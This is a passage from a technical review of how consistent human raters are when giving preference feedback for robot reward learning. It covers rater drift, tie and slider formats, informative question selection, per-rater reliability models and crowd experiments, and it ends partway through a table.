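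The researchers analysed only the answers given with extreme confidence. Watching a crash might change which answers people feel sure about, which would change the averages even if their choices stayed the same. The crash may also have made people more cautious without changing their view of this particular car. Participants' written comments suggest that their view did change, since those who had seen the crash described the car's driving less favourably, but this doesn't prove that the change in view caused the change in choices.

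Dandekar and colleagues propose a version of the Bradley-Terry model for such raters. It replaces each trajectory's total reward with a score that adds up how much better each move is than the rater would expect from the robot in that situation, given what she thinks the robot will do afterwards. For example, a fast pass along a cliff edge gets a high score from a rater who trusts the driver and a low score from one who doesn't.

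They argue that raters should judge behaviour by what the robot will be able to do after training. They tested this with synthetic raters in a small grid containing a goal and a cliff. The robot moved at random a fixed share of the time, and the raters had a belief about how large that share was. When the robot never moved at random, a robot trained on feedback from raters who knew this scored 7.9 on average, while one trained on feedback from raters who thought half its moves were random scored 3.5.

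When half the robot's moves were random, the result was −7.4 if raters believed this and −8.5 if they believed the robot was flawless, because it then learned to walk too close to the cliff. The correct belief did best in three of the four cases. In the fourth, where 10% of moves were random, raters did better by assuming that none were.

Dandekar and colleagues suggest showing raters recent examples of the robot's behaviour while they work, which would deliberately make their answers change over time. For example, a rater might prefer that a clumsy robot take the long way round a vase, but a month later, when the robot has become skilful, prefer the direct route. The standard model would treat the difference between her answers as noise and score the two routes as equally good, even though each answer was right for the robot she had in mind.

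### Should the later answer replace the earlier one?

There is a good case for treating drift in the button-pressing experiment as an error, because the goal didn't change, the clips were identical, and a move toward the button was worth as much in the second half as in the first. If a worker gives a move 5 points and later gives it 7, nothing in the clip explains the difference, and a reward model trained on both scores can only learn a value between them. The researcher therefore has good reason to put the scores from both halves on the same scale before using them.

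Exoskeleton wearers are the best case for the opposite view. A beginner who dislikes strong assistance is right about how it feels that day, but she can't yet know how it will feel once she has learned to walk with it. If she will use the device for months, her later answer is about the experience she will actually have. Holding her to her first choice would make her look consistent but leave the device badly tuned.

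A later preference isn't necessarily a better one, though. *Optimized hip-knee-ankle exoskeleton assistance reduces the metabolic cost of walking* reports that people walked with straighter knees when the device helped them, which might put more load on the joint and do harm over the years. Someone could come to like a setting that is slowly damaging her knees. A tired rater's last answers also aren't better informed than her earlier ones.

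A change in a rater's judgments deserves more trust if independent evidence supports it. The change should last after a night's rest, and it should follow from something the rater has learned, as when a participant in the interviews by Lyu and colleagues discovered that the robot could pick up a fallen can. It is also more credible if beginners move toward the choices of experienced people, as they do with torque preferences. The button-pressing experiment includes no such evidence, so it gives no reason to trust the workers' second set of ratings more than their first.

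The choice affects how a computer should combine old and new answers. In an invented example, a wearer searches for her favourite torque ten times while her true preference rises steadily from 10 to 14 newton-metres. Her choices scatter around it with a standard deviation of 1.7, the figure that Ingraham and colleagues found. An average of all ten will typically miss her current preference by 2.1 newton-metres, mostly because it includes outdated answers, while an average of the last three will typically miss by 1.1.

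If her preference hasn't changed at all, the ranking reverses. The average of all ten answers is off by only 0.5, while the average of the last three is off by 1.0, because discarding seven good answers leaves more noise.

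## Does the way the question is asked change how steady the answers are?

The way a question is asked may change how steady the answers are, but few researchers have checked directly. Yu and colleagues found that binary and scalar ratings were about equally consistent once small mismatches counted as agreement. Lyu and colleagues found that people repeated more of their choices when the screen gave them more help. Most other comparisons of question formats measured only how easy people found the questions and how good the learned reward function was.

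Neither ease of use nor the quality of the learned reward function measures self-consistency. A rater may find a slider easy to use and still put it somewhere different each time. A robot can also learn a good reward function from inconsistent answers if the questions are informative enough, or a poor one from perfectly consistent answers if they are not.

### Forced choices, ties and sliders

Some researchers add an "about equal" button to the forced choice between clip A and clip B. Bıyık and colleagues model the three buttons by adding a number δ, the smallest difference in reward that a rater notices, to the Bradley-Terry formula:

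P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(δ + R(B) − R(A)))

P(about equal) = (e^(2δ) − 1) · P(A) · P(B)

P(B) is the same as P(A) with the clips swapped. The researchers set δ to 1, so when the two clips are equally good, the rater picks A and B 27% of the time each and "about equal" 46% of the time.

If this rater sees the tied pair twice with the extra button available, her answers match only 36% of the time, compared with 50% in a forced choice, so she looks less consistent. But she reverses her choice, picking A once and B once, only 14% of the time, compared with 50% in a forced choice. Counting reversals is therefore a fairer way to compare the two formats than counting matches.

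A slider also lets the rater show how much better one clip is. *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* gives the slider a range from −1 (B is much better) to 1 (A is much better) in steps of 0.1. Without any noise, its position would be

position = (R(A) − R(B)) / c

where c is the gap in reward at which the rater pushes the slider all the way to one end. Some people do this sooner than others, so the program estimates c along with the rewards.

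### Two experiments with a slider

The same paper compared the slider with the three buttons, using a robot that served a drink. People watched pairs of the robot's movements online. Their preferences could differ on the choice of drink, the robot's speed, how high it lifted the drink, which way the pan faced and whether the drink passed over the pan. The first experiment had 18 participants and the second had 14. Each person answered ten questions per method, plus ten more slider questions used to test the results.

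The prediction score in the table is the logarithm of the probability the learned model gave to those ten test answers, so a score closer to zero is better. "Information gain", explained below, is a way of choosing useful pairs. People rated ease once per format, and the last two columns are averages out of 5.

| Experiment | Format | Choice of pairs | Prediction score | Final movement fits my preferences | Ease |
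|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Three buttons | Random | −51.2 | 3.9 | 4.5 |
| First | Slider | Random | −36.2 | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| First | Slider | Information gain | −29.7 | 4.2 | 3.8 |
| Second | Three buttons | Information gain | −46.0 | 4.2 | 4.6 |
| Second | Slider | Information gain | −28.8 | 4.5 | 3.6 |

The slider predicted people's answers much better (p < 0.001), but people found the buttons easier (p < 0.01). They didn't rate the slider as significantly more expressive, and they were about equally happy with the robot's final movement under both formats. The researchers suggest that the task was simple enough for ten questions of either kind to find a good movement.

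The slider has better prediction scores partly because the test questions also used a slider, and button answers give less information about how far a person tends to push one. The researchers repeated the analysis, testing on three slider answers and three button answers from each person in the first experiment. The slider still scored higher, though half of that test used it. The scores are also low in absolute terms. If they use natural logarithms, a model that gave all 21 slider positions the same probability would score about −30, almost as well as the best result in the table.

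The slider answers were hard to predict. The researchers set the standard deviation of the slider noise at 0.35, which best fitted a pilot with three people. If all of that noise came from raters contradicting themselves, the repeatability coefficient would be 0.97, or nearly half the length of the slider. But the noise also includes any part of people's preferences that the reward function couldn't represent, so raters were probably more consistent than this coefficient implies. Separating the two sources would require asking raters the same question more than once.

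People may prefer to avoid numbers. In *PrioriTouch* (2025), 10 of 11 people preferred to describe how a robot's touch felt rather than adjust its strength on a scale. *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026), a paper on assistive robots for people with paralysis, found that giving feedback in ordinary language felt less demanding than making pairwise comparisons. These findings concern workload, not consistency, and free descriptions could easily vary more from one day to the next than button presses.

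### Why programs ask about near-ties

A program that learns from comparisons usually chooses which pairs to ask about. A natural choice is the pair whose answer it can predict least well, but people often can't tell the two options in that pair apart.

Mu, Luan and colleagues (2024) explain in *S-EPOA* how this happens with a popular method that trains several reward models and asks raters about the pair of clips on which the models disagree most. Each model estimates the clips' rewards with some error. The models still agree when one clip is far better, but small errors split them when the clips are almost equally good, so the method favours near-ties. In the paper's experiments with people, raters' choices matched the true order less often as the gap in reward shrank.

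Bıyık and colleagues illustrate the same problem with a self-driving car that has to learn how fast its owner likes to merge, anywhere from 20 to 30 mph. A program could try to halve the range by asking whether she prefers 24.9 or 25.1 mph, but she couldn't feel the difference.

Their solution is to choose the pair with the highest information gain:

information gain = program's uncertainty about the answer − rater's expected uncertainty about the answer

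Uncertainty is measured in bits. A 50–50 guess has one bit of uncertainty and a sure answer has none. In a simplified version of the merging example, the program thinks it equally likely that the owner prefers fast or slow merging, and compares two possible questions:

| | 24.9 or 25.1 mph? | 21 or 29 mph? |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of picking the faster option if she likes speed | 50% | 95% |
| Chance of picking the faster option if she doesn't | 50% | 5% |
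| Program's prediction that she picks the faster option | 50% | 50% |
| Program's uncertainty | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Rater's uncertainty | 1 bit | 0.29 bits |
| Information gain | 0 bits | 0.71 bits |

An older method called volume removal scores questions using only the program's prediction, so it rates the two questions as equally good. It could even select a pair of identical clips. Information gain subtracts the rater's uncertainty, which makes the second question score higher. If she then chooses 29 mph, the program's estimate of the probability that she likes speed rises to 95%, whereas any answer to the first question would leave it at 50%.

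In this calculation, the program estimates the rater's uncertainty from the choice formula. If two clips look alike on screen but have very different rewards, the program will wrongly treat the question as easy.

Other researchers avoid near-ties by favouring clips that look different. Mu and colleagues first teach the simulated robot a range of distinct skills, then choose pairs on which the reward models disagree and the expected difference in performance is large. *CLARIFY* (2025) selects clearly distinguishable pairs from a fixed set of recordings.

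### Are the better questions easier for people?

Bıyık and colleagues compared two methods of choosing questions, information gain and volume removal, with 15 people who judged simulated driving and tossing and 12 who judged a real robot arm. In each task, each person answered 15 questions from each method, in mixed order and without knowing which method each came from. People found the information-gain questions easier in all three tasks (p < 0.005). In the two simulated tasks, they were also less likely to say they couldn't tell the options apart when answering these questions, and they preferred the final behaviour learned from them.

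Raters would probably also repeat more of their answers to such questions, simply because fewer of them are close calls.

The choice of pairs also depends on which clips are available. CRED, a method from Tung and colleagues, draws several reward functions that fit the rater's answers so far and plans the best path for each. It then finds the pair of paths with the highest information gain, and repeats the process in different surroundings, such as gravel instead of grass. The rater compares two sensible plans, because each path is the best one for some plausible set of preferences.

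The 25 people in the user study gave CRED's questions a median of 6 out of 7 for ease, compared with 4.5 for a method that chose among random movements in random surroundings and 5 for one that showed variations on the program's current best guess. They also reported the lowest mental workload with CRED. On the food-delivery task, CRED's learned reward function had a median correlation of 0.78 with the intended one, compared with 0.57 and 0.38 for the other methods. On the cup-carrying task, CRED's lead over random movements (0.97 against 0.75) wasn't statistically significant.

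The random-movement method also selected its pairs by information gain, so subtracting the rater's uncertainty is not enough to make questions easy if the available clips are strange.

Another approach is to tell raters what to look at. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), the program works out which aspects of a task a person's earlier demonstrations covered poorly. A robot carrying coffee might then ask the person to focus on how close it comes to people. In the user study, better-targeted questions and explanations of what to focus on each improved the learned reward function, and the two worked best together. Explanations could also make answers steadier, because a rater who knows what to attend to is less likely to judge by distance one time and by speed the next.

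Without such an explanation, an informative question can give people the wrong idea. *Here's What I've Learned* (Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey, 2021) describes a robot that has learned where to stack dishes but not how high to carry them. It may show a low path that stacks them correctly and a high path that doesn't stack them at all. A person watching would reasonably conclude that the robot still doesn't know where the dishes go. The paper's method chooses questions that are informative and also show what the robot has already learned, and robots that used it learned just as quickly.

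### Stars or choices in a game of cup-and-ball

In *Interactive Robot Task Learning* (Hindemith, Bruns and colleagues, 2022), 30 people taught a humanoid robot to swing a ball on a string into a cup. The researchers randomly assigned each person either to rate every attempt from one to five stars or to choose the better of two attempts. Teaching stopped after five hits in a row or 80 attempts.

The people who made choices got a first hit after 19 attempts on average, and the ball landed in the cup on 30% of all their attempts. For those who gave stars, the figures were 36 attempts and 18%. Yet the two groups' ratings of success, enjoyment, workload, usability and the robot didn't differ significantly. With about 15 people per group, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference, but it provides no evidence that people found making choices easier than giving stars.

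The two formats needed different learning programs, so the researchers checked whether one program was simply better. They replaced the people with cameras that measured how close the ball came to the cup, and ran each program 30 times:

| | Attempts before first hit | Share of hits |
|---|---|---|
| People giving stars | 36 | 18% |
| People choosing | 19 | 30% |
| Camera, star program | 24 | 25% |
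| Camera, choice program | 28 | 19% |

With the camera, the star program had a significantly higher hit rate. Hindemith and colleagues conclude that people's feedback caused the gap in the first experiment, because people are better at comparing than at scoring.

The camera test supports this conclusion, but some of the star group's disadvantage could come from the coarse scale. People could give the star program only five different scores, while the camera gave it exact distances. The choice program got the same kind of information from both people and the camera, namely which attempt was better.

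Interviews suggest that shifting standards also contributed. Several people said they first gave five stars when the ball came close to the cup, then reserved five stars for hits once the robot had succeeded. The number who reported changing strategy is ten in the paper's text but six in a table. None of the 14 people counted in the choice group reported doing so. Even the smaller difference, six against none, would be unlikely by chance (about 2%).

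This kind of drift does less harm in a pairwise comparison, because the rater judges both attempts by the same standard. Pairwise comparisons also avoid the limit of a top score. With star ratings, someone who has already given a near miss five stars can't score the first hit any higher. But a rater whose priorities change can still reverse her choice in a comparison.

Ten people in the choice group thought they had made errors, compared with nine in the star group, and some said the two attempts were too similar. The choice group also replayed attempts more often, so part of its advantage may have come from looking more carefully.

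### Corrections, where doing nothing is also an answer

A person supervising a working robot may not be asked anything. She steps in when something looks wrong, and if she does nothing, many learning programs count that as approval.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*. Each of the 60 participants watched a robot arm place 64 coloured shapes in matching holes and could push the arm toward the right hole at any time. The robot headed for the correct hole in 75% of trials for half the participants and in 25% for the other half. The researchers also varied whether the arm moved directly, exaggerated its path so that people could guess its goal early, or moved misleadingly.

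| | Robot usually right | Robot usually wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes that people failed to correct | 2.8% | 11.3% |
| Correct movements that people "corrected" | 9.8% | 2.0% |
| Wrong decisions per person, out of 64 | About 5 | About 6 |

People made about the same number of wrong decisions with each robot, but they mostly interfered unnecessarily with the good one and mostly let the bad one's mistakes pass. The researchers had expected the reverse. They suggest that people hold a capable robot to a higher standard and give a poor one the benefit of the doubt.

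Tiredness is an unlikely explanation, even though people with the bad robot had to push the arm about twice as often. People missed more corrections in the first half of the experiment than in the second, and tiredness would produce the opposite pattern.

Readable motion had no significant effect on either kind of error, but it did affect when people intervened. They stepped in earlier with the good robot than with the bad one when the motion was direct or exaggerated, but not when it was misleading. With exaggerated motion, the good robot still had 16% of its path left when people stepped in, and the bad one had 4%. The statistical test treated nearly 2,000 corrections as independent although they came from only 60 people, so the timing result is less certain than its p-values suggest.

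## Which assumptions about raters do these studies contradict?

People who supervised the shape-sorting robot made different mistakes depending on how capable it was. The usual way of fitting a reward model can't account for this, because it pools everyone's comparisons to fit a single Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance of choosing a clip depends only on how much its reward exceeds the other clip's.

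Pooling judgments from different raters is still common practice. In *Video2World* (2026), a benchmark for AI coding agents that build interactive simulations from videos, three raters judged each of 81 comparisons. All three agreed on the direction of preference in 31 of them, and raters gave the same answer as before on 8 of 12 hidden repeats. The researchers then fitted one Bradley-Terry model to all 243 judgments. Their error margins account for the choice of videos but not the choice of raters.

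A fit like this rests on five assumptions:

| Assumption | What it means | How it stands against the robot studies |
|---|---|---|
| Errors are independent | One odd answer doesn't make another more likely | Contradicted within a rater, nearly untested between raters |
| Errors depend only on the reward gap | Beliefs about the robot and earlier clips don't matter | Strained |
| All raters are equally reliable | One value of β fits everybody | Strained |
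| Preferences stay fixed | A rater's answers in March still hold in June | Contradicted for exoskeleton wearers, mostly untested for comparisons of videos |
| Everyone shares one reward function | People differ only by noise | Contradicted for exoskeletons, strained for robots that people watch |

The button-pressing experiment contradicts the assumption that a rater's errors are independent of each other. Far more workers became stricter or more generous overall in the second half than independent errors would explain. The averages that Yu and colleagues published don't show whether different workers made errors on the same clips. The high scores for the last step of the tea-making recording suggest that raters can make the same mistake, since the robot had already dropped the cup.

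The second assumption fails if people judge the same behaviour differently in different circumstances. In the driving experiment by Dandekar and colleagues, the video people saw beforehand had a small effect on which driving they preferred. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) reports a similar effect on ratings of a virtual dog. The researchers scripted the dog's behaviour and compared people's ratings of the first step of the final episode. People whose dog had behaved badly in the first two episodes rated that step more positively than people whose dog had done well or fairly well (p < 0.01). Because this study collected ratings of a virtual dog, not comparisons of robot behaviour, it is fairer to say that the evidence casts doubt on the assumption than that it contradicts it.

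Showing that raters differ in reliability is surprisingly hard. The four navigation raters were about equally consistent on the disturbance question. Some people in the larger follow-up were far less consistent, but five repeated clips per person are too few to establish how much raters really differ.

Raters can score more generously over time without changing their pairwise choices, but the preferences of first-time exoskeleton wearers did shift toward more torque. Preferences also depended on what the wearer was doing. In the ankle experiment by Baek and colleagues, people who walked faster tended to prefer a stronger push that peaked earlier in the stride. A reward function that includes only the device's settings can't represent this effect of walking speed.

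The evidence against a single shared reward function is strongest for torque. In the study by Ingraham and colleagues, preferred torque settings varied far more between people than across one person's repeated choices. A setting halfway between the lowest and highest preferred torques would be almost 6 newton-metres from each.

### What 76.3% agreement implies

Suppose a rater gives her usual answer to a clip with probability p each time, independently. Her two answers match if both are usual or both are unusual, so

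repeat agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

and solving for p gives

p = (1 + √(2 × agreement − 1)) / 2

The binary raters in the button-pressing experiment repeated 76.3% of their verdicts. That makes p equal to (1 + √0.526) / 2, or about 0.86, so they would give an unusual answer about 14% of the time. More verdicts changed (24%) because either the first or the second answer can be the unusual one. For raters comparing videos of a robot moving cans, the same calculation gives 12% unusual answers with the plain screen and 6% with the FARPLS interface.

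This calculation treats every clip as equally difficult. Suppose instead that a rater is certain about half the clips and guesses at random on the rest. She repeats 100% of her answers on the first half and 50% on the second, which averages 75%. A rater with p = 0.854 on every clip also repeats 75%, so we can't tell the two apart by their average agreement. The first rater needs an "about equal" button, while the second needs to be more careful.

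Showing each clip a third time doesn't distinguish the two raters, because both would give three matching answers on 62.5% of clips. A fourth showing does distinguish them, because the coin-tosser would split two against two on 19% of clips and the other rater on 9%. A hundred clips would usually be enough to detect this difference, but that means 400 judgments, and the rater may start to recognise the clips.

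If clips vary in difficulty, 76.3% agreement could mean that the rater gives an unusual answer anywhere from 14% to 24% of the time on average. At the upper end, the rater has no usual answer for nearly half the clips, and the answers counted as "unusual" are random choices between two equally likely options.

Drift also complicates the calculation, because it too produces contradictions. *Separating response variability from structural inconsistency to test models of risky decision making* (Birnbaum and Bahra, 2012) uses a theory that separates random error from changes in preference. It assumes that a person's true preference may change between blocks of questions but stays the same within a block, where repeated answers differ only by random error.

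For example, suppose a rater repeats 90% of her answers within a block and 76.3% between blocks. The first figure implies an error rate of about 5% per answer. Her answers in different blocks will match 90% of the time on items where her preference hasn't changed, and 10% of the time where it has reversed. An average of 76.3% therefore implies that her preference reversed on about 17% of items. The button-pressing experiment had no repeats within either half, so its 76.3% figure can't be used to separate errors from reversed preferences.

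### What voting can and can't repair

If errors are independent, asking more than once works well. The majority of three votes is the usual answer with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

At p = 0.86, this is about 95%, and five votes bring it to 98%.

Majority voting doesn't make answers to a true tie more consistent, because the majority of three coin tosses is as random as a single toss. Suppose a researcher collects three votes on every clip and later repeats the procedure. The two sets of majority answers will match 89% of the time for the rater with p = 0.854 on every clip, up from 75% for single answers, but still only 75% of the time for the rater who tosses a coin on half the clips.

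That isn't always a problem. If two clips are equally good, a reward model is right to give them equal rewards. But Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that people can waver for other reasons. Someone who picks A over B in 75% of contexts may have a weak preference, which is reasonable to train on. Others may have no preference and answer only because the task requires it, or may be responding to the wording or order of the options. The standard formula can't distinguish these cases.

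Voting also can't correct an error that everyone shares, such as misreading the same camera angle. Errors can also be partly shared. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that stressful working conditions could shift many raters' judgments in the same direction. Their paper proposes a hypothesis and a way to test it, without data from raters, but the statistical argument holds for any shared influence. If n votes have an average correlation of ρ, they are worth only

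n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent votes. With a correlation of 0.2, ten votes are worth 3.6, and no number of votes is worth more than five. Even this formula is optimistic, because it covers only random scatter. A shift in the average answer survives voting even if the raters' errors are otherwise independent.

Repeating questions won't reveal a stable bias either. Ghafouri's team gives the example of a person who takes "helpful" to mean "informative". Her answers may be perfectly consistent, but they answer a different question from the one the researchers meant. Similarly, one navigation rater could read "efficient" as "fast" and another as "direct". Asking them how they understood the word would reveal more than showing them the clips again.

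### Giving each rater a reliability

Pooling careful and careless raters adds noise and also makes large reward gaps look similar. Suppose half the raters toss a coin and the other half follow the Bradley-Terry formula. On a pair with a reward gap of 3 (taking β as 1), the careful raters choose the better clip 95% of the time, so the pooled figure is 73%, which implies a gap of about 1. With a gap of 6, the pooled figure is 75%, which implies a gap of about 1.1. The program still ranks the clips correctly, but it estimates nearly the same gap for both pairs.

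An obvious remedy is to give each rater her own β. Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, use the formula

P(rater s picks A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β_s × (R(A) − R(B))))

where β_s is 1 for an ideal rater, 0 for one who clicks at random and −1 for one who systematically picks the worse option. Their program estimates rewards and reliabilities together. It starts from a guess, gives a higher β to raters who usually pick the option with the higher estimated reward, and then re-estimates the rewards with more weight on those raters. It repeats these steps until the numbers settle. The researchers don't need test questions with known answers, but they do need to know who gave each answer.

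The choice of formula matters because people make careless mistakes even on obvious pairs. Crowd-BT, an earlier model that Shejole and colleagues use for comparison, assumes that each rater reverses her answer with a fixed probability. If a rater picks the better clip 88% of the time when the gap is 4, the formula above predicts that she will pick it 99% of the time when the gap is 10, while Crowd-BT predicts about 90%. Christiano and colleagues also accounted for careless mistakes, by assuming that a fixed share of answers are random. Another model, FactorBT, allows for raters influenced by irrelevant features, such as a clip's position on the screen, if the researchers recorded those features.

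Reliability may be hard to estimate when there are only two options. *REALM* (2026), a method for training language models on answers from good and bad raters, learns one reliability value per rater. On four datasets with more than two options, it estimated the good rater's reliability at 0.81 to 0.99, when the true value was 0.9. On a two-option dataset, its estimate was 0.28. The values there were misleading, but the method still ranked the raters correctly, which may be enough to decide whom to trust more.

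*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to simulated robots. Its method gives each rater a trust value between −1 and 1. The method mostly ignores raters with values near zero and reverses the answers of raters with negative values. If every value is 1, it is the ordinary Bradley-Terry fit.

The answers alone can't distinguish a reward function from its exact opposite, because both explain the answers equally well if every trust value also changes sign. The program therefore starts with equal trust and no reward differences, so that the majority determines the direction. It got the direction right in all 200 simulated runs with three reliable raters and one reversed rater, but never with one reliable rater and three reversed ones. A version that started from a large random guess succeeded in only 36% of the runs with three reliable raters and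 one reversed rater.

Hosseini and colleagues acknowledge that this is majority rule and doesn't guarantee a correct answer. Their proof that rewards and trust can be recovered also requires raters to judge some of the same pairs, but in their robot simulations, no two raters did. All the raters were synthetic, so it is still unknown how often real raters are reversed rather than careless.

These models could also treat unusual taste as unreliability. If nine exoskeleton wearers like a strong push and one likes a gentle push, a model that assumes one shared reward function will give the tenth wearer a low or negative reliability value, however consistent she is. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by treating differences between people as real preferences and estimating noise only from each person's own repeated answers. This approach seems safer for a device or household robot that has to suit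 one person, but it would also count a person's consistent mistakes as preferences.

### Reliability that varies from question to question

A single β per rater still implies that a rater is equally careful with every question. Merker and colleagues, whose robot tells people what to focus on, instead give each question a separate β for every feature of the robot's behaviour. A β of zero for speed means that the person ignored speed when answering.

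The program sets these values before requesting feedback, based on what the person is meant to notice, so they are assumptions about her attention rather than measurements of it. If she is meant to judge distance but also notices speed, the program may attribute the effect of speed to distance.

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, use a language model to estimate the probability D that a particular answer reflects a cognitive bias. They then set

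β = 1 / (1 + e^(−k × (θ − D)))

where θ is the threshold and k determines how sharply trust falls around it. With a threshold of 0.5 and k = 10, an answer with a 20% chance of bias gets a β of 0.95, and one with an 80% chance gets 0.05. The method looks at the answer as well as the question, so a rater who avoids a common trap keeps her influence.

The method that Horter and colleagues tested on written questions with simulated raters needs a detector that can recognise the bias. For robot videos, the detector would have to recognise, for example, that a rater is harsher on a robot because it has just performed well. That depends on what the rater saw earlier, which the two clips she is comparing don't show.

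### Ties, changing preferences and different tastes

Allowing ties is the simplest of these changes. Baek's team uses a model with a threshold of 0.15 on the scale of preference strength and random noise with a standard deviation of 0.20. It predicts a tie 55% of the time when two settings are equally good, and predicts that the wearer will choose the better one 96% of the time when the difference is 0.5. But the threshold and noise are the same for every wearer, so the model can't account for some wearers feeling smaller differences than others. Estimating these values for each wearer would take repeated comparisons.

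The same model allows a person's preferences to vary with walking speed or load. Feedback at one speed partly informs its estimates at similar speeds. With five settings per speed, its estimates correlated at 0.72 with those based on all the data, compared with 0.64 when the researchers fitted each speed separately. The model could in principle treat time the same way, so that last week's answers count for more than last year's.

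Sharing information between estimates would work only if preferences change gradually. In simulations where preferences at different speeds were unrelated, it produced worse estimates than fitting each speed separately. Preferences might change too abruptly when a wearer suddenly learns to use the device, or when a rater discovers that the robot can pick up a fallen can.

Other models describe how preferences change. In Birnbaum and Wan's model, a person's true preferences fluctuate over time, and her answers also contain random errors. In robotics, Bıyık's *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) includes a method for rewards that change over time and another that uses rankings to learn several reward functions at once.

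Several reward functions are necessary when people want incompatible things. One exoskeleton wearer might strongly prefer an early push and be indifferent between a middle and a late one, while another strongly prefers a late push and is indifferent between the other two. In their pooled answers, early and late each beat middle 73% of the time and tie with each other. A single Bradley-Terry model fits these figures perfectly, but it describes someone who likes both extremes and dislikes the middle, which is true of neither wearer.

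*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) describes the same problem with language models, using raters who prefer short or long texts. One earlier solution fits as many reward models as there are raters. It requires the number of raters, but not a record of who gave each answer. It worked in synthetic tests, but nobody had shown that it worked on larger problems, and it cannot accommodate a new user.

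The models need different information, and much of it is cheap to record during data collection but impossible to recover afterwards:

| What the model allows | Extra data it needs |
|---|---|
| Unequal reliability | Who gave each answer, and preferably some items that several raters judged |
| A habit of choosing one side | Where each clip appeared on the screen |
| Ties | An "about equal" button, and repeats to estimate each person's threshold |
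| Changing preferences | When each answer came, and some old items shown again later |
| Effects of activity or circumstances | Walking speed, load or other conditions for each answer |
| Different tastes | Who gave each answer or how many groups to expect, and enough answers from each person or group |

### How much can a wrong model distort the reward?

None of these models describes people perfectly, so it matters how much a small error in the model can distort the learned reward. The main theoretical results are about demonstrations, in which a person shows the robot what to do, rather than comparisons.

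In *Human irrationality* (2021), a short-sighted person in a simulated grid heads for a small reward nearby because she doesn't look far enough ahead to see a larger one. A program that assumes she sees everything and makes only random mistakes will infer that the distant reward isn't much better. Across the paper's simulations, assuming the wrong kind of irrationality did more damage than the irrationality itself. With an accurate model of her short-sightedness, the program could sometimes learn more from her than from a perfectly rational person.

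Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that when the possible actions are continuous, such as steering angles, a model of the person can be almost exactly right and still lead to a very large error in the inferred reward. Their proof alters the person's behaviour at exactly the actions in the data set, which is unlikely to happen in practice.

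The encouraging result is that, under a smoothness condition,

average squared error in the reward's parameters ≤ (2 / c) × average error in the model of the person

Here c measures how sharply the data favour one set of parameters over others, and the model's error is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. If c is 0.5 and the model's error is 0.05, the squared error is at most 0.2. Halving the model's error halves this limit, so a better model of people gives a better guarantee even if it is still imperfect.

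The condition, called strong log-concavity, roughly means that once raising a reward parameter makes an action less attractive, raising it further can't make the action more attractive again. Hong and colleagues found that many natural biases satisfy it, but it could fail for the raters in robot studies even if the theorem extended to comparisons. Adding a fixed rate of careless answers to the Bradley-Terry formula, as Christiano and colleagues did, breaks the condition for answers that favor an option with clearly lower reward.

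## How much does inconsistency harm what the robot learns?

A limit on the error in a reward function doesn't show how well the robot will perform. A researcher could test how inconsistency affects performance by training one robot per rater and checking whether the more self-consistent raters produced better robots. Yu and colleagues had the data for this test, because they measured each rater's self-consistency in the button-pressing experiment and later trained a separate program on each rater's answers. They didn't report whether the more self-consistent raters' programs performed better, so the available evidence is less direct.

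### Fifty raters and a formula

Metcalf and colleagues trained a simulated two-legged figure to stand, walk and run. For each task, one version learned from people, one from a synthetic rater, and one directly from the task's hand-written reward function. The synthetic rater always chose the clip that scored higher on that function.

The figure's training included ten rounds of questions. In each round, 50 people judged each of 200 pairs of clips, and could answer "equal" or "cannot tell" instead of choosing a clip. The researchers took the majority answer for each pair, dropped the pairs that most people couldn't judge, and used 100 of the rest to update the reward model. Altogether, 2,033 people in 46 countries gave about 280,000 answers. The last round came at step 190,000, and the figure then practised until step 500,000 without further feedback.

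The table gives each version's average score as a share of what the version trained on the task's own reward function achieved.

| Task | People, up to the last round | Synthetic rater, up to the last round | People, afterwards | Synthetic rater, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| Walk | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Run | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.60 |

The two kinds of feedback worked about equally well until the questions stopped. After that, the figures trained by people fell behind on all three tasks, especially standing.

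The fairest comparison comes from the first round, when people and the synthetic rater judged exactly the same pairs. After 20,000 more steps of practice, the figures trained on people's answers scored higher than those trained on the synthetic rater's, with 0.66 against 0.54 for standing, 0.87 against 0.69 for walking and 1.01 against 0.96 for running. Yet the crowd's majority answer matched the synthetic rater's on only 71% of pairs for standing, 75% for walking and 58% for running. For running, the two sets of answers differed on 42% of pairs but produced almost equally good runners.

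Agreement between raters doesn't explain the results either. Kappa was about 0.1 in the first round, when people's answers worked best relative to the synthetic rater's, and 0.45 in the last, just before people's answers fell behind. Metcalf and colleagues attribute the early advantage to ties. Most early clips showed a figure flailing at random, and people often rated two clips as equal, while the synthetic rater always picked a winner.

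The late disadvantage is harder to explain. The researchers suggest that people may have struggled to tell good movements from slightly better ones, but they may also have agreed with each other on a different goal. People taught one figure to walk, but it ended up running, with both feet off the ground at times. The synthetic rater used the same formula that scored the figures, so the scores counted against people wherever their idea of walking differed from what the formula rewarded.

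Nobody judged the same pair twice, so the experiment didn't measure how consistent each rater was. Taking the majority of 50 answers also removes most random errors before they reach the reward model. The late gap therefore probably reflects errors or tastes that many raters shared, and a figure trained by one inconsistent person could do much worse.

### Why didn't the clearest pairs teach best?

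If disagreement between raters does harm, removing the disputed pairs should help. Metcalf and colleagues tested this with the first-round answers. They trained figures on the 100 pairs with the highest agreement, the 100 with the lowest, or 100 chosen at random:

| Pairs used for training | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|
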